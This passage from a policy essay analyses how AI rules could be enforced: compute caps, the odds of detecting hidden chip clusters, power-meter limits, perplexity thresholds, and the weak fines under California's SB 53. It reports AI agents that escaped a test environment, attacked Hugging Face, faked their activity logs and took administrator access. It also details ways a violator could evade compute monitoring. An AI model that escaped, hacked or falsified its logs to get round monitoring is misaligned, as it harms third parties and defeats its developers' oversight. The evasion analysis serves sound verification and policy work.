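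Anthropic could also report how many exchanges each network made in the month before a ban and in the first and third months after it, including exchanges from new accounts traced to the same network. It would have to run its current detection software on its older records too, because otherwise better detection would look like more distillation. OpenAI and Google would need to publish matching figures, because a network that disappears from Claude may have moved to their models.

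To measure wrongful bans, an independent reviewer would have to check Anthropic's decisions. The reviewer could examine 1,000 bans chosen at random, including those that nobody appealed. If 20 were mistakes, that would suggest about 228,000 wrongful bans among the 11.4 million, more than five times the number found through appeals.

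## Whether a breach of a compute cap can be detected

To detect a secret training run that broke a compute cap, an agency would have to find the chips and then work out what they had been used to compute. It would have no record of the run comparable to the one an AI company has of every exchange with its models, including those made through false accounts. Breaches of a lower cap are harder to detect because they require fewer chips.

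### The proposed caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which include numbers. Aaron Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre each wrote one of these four in 2025. Koopmanschap also worked on the fourth, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Bans computing faster than |
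| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

No government has put any of these bans into force, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only brings duties. An American executive order of 2023 temporarily required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

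The higher caps, such as 10^27 FLOP, would not have stopped many of this year's best models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the state of the art.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts lower the cap whenever better training methods let a model reach a given level of performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^24 within ten years to keep covering models of the same ability. If the compute needed fell tenfold every year, the cap would have to fall that far within three years.

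### Monitored chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared chips. They think the first two would still be feasible under a low cap, but not the third.

Inspectors would first have owners move their chips into known buildings. They would then install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations. If they still had doubts, they could cut off the building's power. This works for a run of any size, though a lower cap means more buildings to watch. It assumes that the host government gives inspectors access to the power switch, and the paper doesn't examine disputes over sovereignty.

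New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible for now. But Chinese companies already make AI chips, so tracking would need China's cooperation.

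Hidden capacity consists of chips that inspectors don't know about and that could be used to breach the cap. If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would have to cover every chip sold by then, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably taken into China. Aguirre's proposal and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues would both ban large runs, but Koopmanschap and Barten found no measures in either for locating hidden chips.

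### What satellites and electricity records reveal

Epoch AI has tried to map the largest AI data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it traced 78% of the chips, or 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

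Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of those 4.5 million as well, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough and high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is or what it is being used for. Epoch says that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it", quoted in 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*. It adds that its method can miss centres below 100 megawatts (MW), which together could hold a lot of compute.

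Satellites can find a data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

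Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW and mostly fail below that. They cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites is a very small sample, and a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail well below 10 MW.

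Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than this. But their satellite estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, they think inspectors couldn't entirely rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they expect the larger one would be hard to conceal.

Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, whereas most offices and shops use less at night. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate, and inspectors could visit that many. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity. Inspectors would also need the power company's records, and a government hiding a data centre could tell the company to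 withhold or alter them.

### How long a hidden site would need

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but a training run might get 4 × 10^14 useful ones. The time a site needs to reach a cap is then

cap ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

| H100s at the site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
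| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Whether a developer can hide a breach depends on how high the cap is. Exceeding a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100s at a site drawing roughly 80 MW, which should be visible by satellite. A developer could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP by running 1,000 H100s for a month, in a building that could look ordinary from the outside.

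The caps that are easiest to enforce prohibit the least. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a developer could reach 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months. That is more compute than most of this year's Claude models needed, yet under the 10^27 proposals it would breach only the duty to get a licence, not the ban. The times in the table are minimums, because a developer working in secret would also need chips for experiments and staff who kept quiet.

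Limits on speed avoid part of this problem. Inspectors could check compliance by counting chips, without learning what the chips had computed. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP per second equals about 10,000 H100s running at their peak, which is also about the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. A site of that size would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

At the other extreme, Scher and colleagues want clusters above 16 H100s to be monitored. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold for their ban, so the rule leaves a wide margin of safety. But inspectors have no realistic way to spot 16 chips from outside, and would have to depend on tracking, honest declarations and informants.

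### The least-watched route

A developer that wants to break a cap can choose how. It could lie about a run it has declared, do secret work in a data centre the inspectors know about, or use one they don't. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that a rational violator will pick whichever route gives the lowest chance of being caught. If p1, p2 and p3 are the chances of detection on the three routes, the overall chance is

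p = min(p1, p2, p3).

Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations, 80% of secret runs at known sites and 30% of runs at hidden sites. The violator uses a hidden site, so the chance of detection is 30%. Catching 99% of false declarations instead of 95% would not change this. Adding a second, independent method that also catches 30% of runs at hidden sites would raise the chance to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

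This is good reason to worry about hidden capacity, because most of the measures in the eight proposals concern chips that inspectors know about. But a violator has to know which route is weakest to exploit it. A government that overestimates what foreign satellites can detect may choose a route that inspectors watch more closely, or give up on evading the cap.

Baker and colleagues note another exception. A violator can combine breaches that may each be too small to notice, for example by doing some secret work at a known site and the rest at a hidden one. The overall chance of detection could then be lower than any of the three figures suggests.

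One proposal has six largely independent layers of checks, each covering every route to a breach. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Governments could start the three that rely on people with relatively little preparation. Violators could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make more progress.

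People may be the best source of evidence about small sites, where satellites are not much help. But a site with 1,000 chips needs fewer staff than one with 100,000, so fewer people could report it, and a government can choose loyal staff. Baker and colleagues deal mainly with work that takes thousands of chips several months, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors to catch much smaller runs.

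### What a power meter can prove

At a known data centre, inspectors could install a meter on the power supply and compare the energy used with the energy the declared work should have needed. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much secret computing such a meter could miss, assuming that nobody has tampered with it and that the declared work really ran.

The difficulty is that some operations use far more energy than others. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the most expensive ones in their tests took about 25 times as much as the cheapest. The same meter reading is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computing. They measure the room this leaves for cheating with a ratio:

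β = the most hidden computing the meter can't rule out ÷ the most declared computing the machine could do in that time.

If β is 0, the owner cannot hide any work from the meter. If β is 1, the owner could hide as much work as the whole machine could have done openly. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic than the declared work.

Hidden work can use only as much energy as inspectors could mistake for declared work, and it has to fit into the machine's spare time. More declared work lets more hidden energy use go unnoticed but leaves less spare time. The paper derives a formula for each limit, takes the smaller of the two, and finds the amount of declared work that allows the most hidden work.

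With the A100 measurements, this worst case gives a β of 1.16, even if inspectors can also confirm what kind of arithmetic the declared work used. This is an upper bound and may be unattainable. Kimpson and colleagues also ran honest and dishonest workloads that used the same total energy, and the dishonest ones reached a β of up to 0.41. On their assumptions, the true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, so a power meter alone provides weak evidence.

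Inspectors can lower this ceiling if they know more. If they rerun the declared work on their own chips at the same clock speed, the ceiling drops to 0.34. If they can also assume that the hidden work resembles the computing in a real language model, it drops to 0.071, and a further assumption about the chip's background power use brings it to 0.059. But inspectors have no practical way yet to observe the clock speed, and if they don't know it, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1.

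Even 0.059 would be too loose for a strict cap. If it held for a monitored site of 10,000 H100s, the owner could hide about 6 × 10^17 operations a second. That would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days and 10^25 in about 200 days, but 10^27 would take more than 50 years. The figure comes from tests of single chips of one older model, using the chips' own energy counters, and the paper doesn't show that it would hold for a whole building or how to extend the result to one.

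### Splitting a run

A developer could also try to keep each part of a large run below the threshold. Whether that breaks the rule depends on how the rule defines a run. If every stage of training counted separately, a developer could openly put a model through ten stages of 10^24 FLOP each and use 10^25 FLOP in total. Because this avoidance wouldn't break the rule, inspections couldn't prevent it.

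The proposals partly address this. Scher and colleagues would separately ban more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training (further training after the main run). Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable. A simpler rule would count all the computing behind a model, including any used to train an earlier model it started from. A developer could then get around the cap only by hiding where the model came from. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose on-chip receipts that are meant to reveal a model's origin, but these would work only on chips that carry them.

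Developers can also split a training run across sites, using methods like Google DeepMind's that need far less communication between chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list this low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make a given cap harder to maintain, because training can move to smaller sites and perhaps to consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues therefore treat chips in many locations as one large cluster if a single organisation controls them.

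If 10,000 H100s worked as efficiently in 100 scattered containers as in one building, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Each container would do only 10^23 FLOP, draw about 0.1 MW and look like ordinary commercial equipment. In practice, slower connections between containers would probably leave the chips idle some of the time.

Spreading the chips out also gives inspectors more chances to find them. If each of 100 containers had an independent chance q of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − (1 − q)^100, which is 63% if q is 1% but only about 10% if q is 0.1%. The real chance is probably higher, because the containers would share suppliers, staff and payments, and one discovery could lead to the rest. A developer would have to weigh this risk against that of using a single large building, which satellites would probably notice.

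A company with many monitored data centres could instead hide a little work in each. At a β of 0.059, it could hide more than one site's worth of computing across twenty sites of 10,000 chips each. Baker and colleagues warn about small breaches adding up in this way, and inspectors would have to compare records across all the sites to notice it.

### Limits based on perplexity

Compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity as a more direct one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

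In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported that the loss of the company's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed such limits on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would use perplexity alongside other tests and raise the limits as safety techniques improve.

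Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the perplexity stays the same. For this reason, a staff member of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better measure than compute, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

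Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, can make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

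IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* relays Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on an index of general ability, where a higher score is better.

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of ability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies.

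Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game a perplexity limit. For example, they say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit would be useful, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, though they prefer other ways to slow development.

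Gaming is a bigger problem when a model's score at predicting unseen text is used to enforce a limit than when it is used for research. Companies comparing their own models want an accurate score, and the score is hard to inflate. But a company trying to stay within a limit would want a low score, which is easy to produce. Inspectors would need the model itself, a secret set of test texts and some assurance that the company hadn't weakened the model for the test.

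OpenAI's published figures can't yet support such checks. The company measured them on its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would verify the safety milestone developers must reach.

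A perplexity limit also does not help inspectors find a secret model. They can measure a model's perplexity only after they have found the model, whereas chips take up space and use electricity whether or not their owner cooperates. An agreement based on perplexity would therefore still need a search for hidden chips.

### After inspectors find a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and say they don't specify what response would deter violations. Baker and colleagues also leave out enforcement, apart from a few technical checks that could also block forbidden work. They compare this separation of checking from enforcement to the system for nuclear weapons, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. But the United States and China, the two countries best able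 to break a compute cap, can each veto the Council's decisions.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that regulators seize illicit chips and fine data centres. A government can impose these penalties on a company in its own territory, but not on another government that ordered the run.

The response might also come too late. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break a cap of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. If inspectors found the site in the third month, its owner would already have copied the model elsewhere. Because a state would keep the gain even if caught, a 30% chance of punishment would deter it only if the penalty were more than three times the expected gain. If the state expected a decisive military advantage, it is hard to think of a sanction that large, and other countries might be reluctant to impose it.

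Stopping the run before it finished would reduce the gain instead. At a monitored site, inspectors might only have to cut the power. At a hidden site on a rival's territory, other states might have to use sabotage or military force, which the rival could treat as an act of war. Neither Koopmanschap and Barten nor Baker and colleagues work out which of these threats other states would be willing to carry out, or whether a government tempted to break the cap would believe them.

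## What would make AI developers obey licensing and reporting laws

A large AI developer can't hide its identity the way a chip smuggler hides the real buyer's, but it can hide what its models did or what its safety tests found. Suppose, as in the running example, that the authorities notice a quarter of breaches and penalise half of the culprits within their reach. Smugglers face only a 5% chance of punishment because some are never identified and others live abroad. A developer with offices in San Francisco can be identified and is within reach, so its chance would be 12.5%.

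Authorities may notice fewer of a developer's breaches than of a smuggler's. Customs officers can open a crate, but often only the developer's own staff have seen the results of a failed safety test, and the law may not require the developer to report them.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of its risk assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

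New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the California law closely. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois added a yearly independent audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins says has no equivalent in the other two states.

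The EU's AI Act covers more models and allows much larger fines. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to withdraw it. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must disclose | Who checks | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
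| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and yearly revenue above $500 million | Framework, risk summaries, serious incidents within 15 days | Nobody routinely | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | The same | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | An independent auditor, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
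| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessments and technical documents to the AI Office, serious incidents without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Some of the best models may fall outside the American laws, because most of this year's Claude models reportedly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

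### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. In August a state official told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, two of which require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. None of these three fits the attack on Hugging Face.

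The fourth is closer, because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The broadcaster KQED points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break out, so lawyers could argue about whether the test was designed to provoke the deception. The risk condition is so vague that a developer could dispute it in almost any case without a disaster.

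The legislature had narrowed the law shortly before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists late amendments that limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. If the state official was right, OpenAI could lawfully have not reported the attack to OES, and the original fine would have made no difference. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

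### How little $1 million is

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

Suppose a company of this size finds a serious problem just before releasing a model. Disclosing it would delay the release by four weeks, and the model would add 5% to the company's revenue, or about $65 million a week. Concealing the problem therefore brings in about $260 million. The company keeps this money even if the authorities find out later, so the break-even chance of punishment is G/L. For a $1 million fine, that is 26,000%, which means the company would do better to conceal the problem even if the state caught every breach. Even if only a tenth of the $260 million were profit, that profit would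 be 26 times the fine.

The table shows what else the same company could lose, assuming yearly revenue of $68 billion, which is four times Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter.

| What happens if the company is caught | Loss | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine for a first violation in an American state | $1 million | Above 100% |
| Fine for a later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | Above 100% |
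| A regulator blocks the model for 12 weeks | $780 million | 33% |
| Largest EU fine | $2.04 billion | 13% |
| Customers who leave take 5% of its revenue for a year | $3.4 billion | 8% |

With a 12.5% chance of punishment, the EU fine would almost cancel the gain. But the EU bases its fine on revenue from the previous financial year, which makes it a much weaker deterrent for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A fine of 3% of four times that amount would be $168 million, less than the assumed gain.

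The loss of customers is the hardest consequence to estimate. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* expects the new disclosures and audits to affect what companies ask of their AI suppliers. A bank that must show its regulator that its software is safe might drop a supplier with a bad audit, but most people who use a chatbot to write emails probably won't read the audit.

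Civil liability could cost a company more than any of these fines if a problem it had concealed later hurt people, because the victims' lawyers could use the company's own test results to show that it had known. This also gives companies a reason not to run tests or record the results.

A developer may also obey more willingly if its rivals have to obey too. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that when Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it argued that without such a law companies might face incentives to put growth ahead of safety. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. A company that expected to disclose its problems anyway loses little by supporting a law that makes its competitors disclose theirs.

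### Auditors, incident reports and employees

ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

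An outsider can check whether a company has published a document by reading its website. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its commitment to publish risk assessments for its latest models, including assessments of the danger of losing control of them. An industry critic quoted by Albergotti objected that SB 53 penalises "the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That is largely true, but a regulator can prove that a document is missing far more easily than that a test was badly run.

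The Illinois audits should reveal more. Auditors will check each year whether a developer has followed its framework and send the full report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency. The public will get a redacted summary. But the developer hires the auditor, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The developer also writes the framework. One that promises to "consider" outside testing will pass more easily than one that promises to do it before every release, so fining developers for breaking their promises encourages them to promise less. Regulators could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for frameworks.

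Incident reports have a similar weakness. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models less will have fewer incidents to report. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A better rule would count the 15 days from when a competent developer should have noticed the incident.

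In that case, the victim detected the breakout. Companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Breakouts that stay inside a company are easier to hide. California's complaint describes agents gaining administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, which no outsider would have seen.

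Employees would have seen a developer's violations. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on their response to anyone who reports through it.

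If 50 employees know about a concealed incident and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. But employees talk to each other, share managers and may own stock that would fall in value, so the chance could be much lower. The legislature also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although contractors do some safety testing. California offers whistleblowers no reward. Giving them a share of the fine, as American securities law does, wouldn't help much, because even 30% of $1 million is less than many AI researchers would risk by losing their jobs.

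### What METR could and could not establish

An outside evaluator can look for problems that nobody has reported. This autumn, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's claims about risk, with access to material the public hasn't seen.

The first review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), examined the claim that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals Anthropic didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also convinced METR that the company's monitoring was weaker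 than the published evidence suggested.

A reader of the public report could not have learned that last point, so private access clearly helped. But METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. A reviewer would have to run new tests to solve that problem, because a company's files contain only what the company's methods found.

In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and a companion review said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move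 faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders now have to take METR's word for the estimate.

Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's review influenced this statement. METR's criticism doesn't show that Anthropic broke any law, because a company can understate a risk in good faith.

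Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. OpenAI did the same after the Hugging Face attack, but limited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A prosecutor would ask those questions first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California needs stronger independent assessment and more information about serious incidents. If the law set the period and the questions, a developer couldn't exclude the most damaging ones.

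### Approval before release

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress that would go further. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Releases are public, so the regulator would notice an unlicensed one on the first day and could stop it. The developer could then evade the law only by misleading the regulator when it applies, and it would risk losing permission to sell the model, a much larger loss than a state fine.

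Approval before release wouldn't by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing one of the two models involved and hadn't released it, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch such tests. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The evaluators would need enough expertise to understand what they saw, and enough independence to report it even after working beside the same engineers for a year.

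Licensing does more harm than reporting when the regulator is wrong or slow. Under the assumptions above, each week of unnecessary delay costs the company $65 million, and its customers go without a better model. An understaffed regulator could cause many weeks of delay.

### The first case

Nobody appears to have brought a case under SB 53's penalty section as of early December 2026. In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaching the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

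California has instead sued OpenAI under older laws. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. In the complaint, he says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

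Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models, which could cost it much more than a fine under SB 53.

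The first court to hear a case under SB 53 would have to decide how to count violations. If a company filed an incident report 90 days late, the court might count one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or 90 violations, with a total penalty of up to $90 million. Even the larger sum is about half a day of Anthropic's revenue. The court would also have to decide how optimistic a company's statements about its own safety can be before they are unreasonable, and how precise a promise must be for the court to find that the company broke it.

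What other developers learned from a violation would depend on how the Attorney General discovered it. If the evidence came from an employee, developers would have to assume that their own staff might talk, but if it came from the company's website, they would learn only to publish on time.

Some evidence should arrive sooner, because from 1 January 2027 OES must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on disclosures from whistleblowers. Both reports will be anonymous and combine figures from all companies. If OES counts no incidents in a year when OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times, lawmakers can't tell from that number whether developers ignored the law or the law required too little of them.
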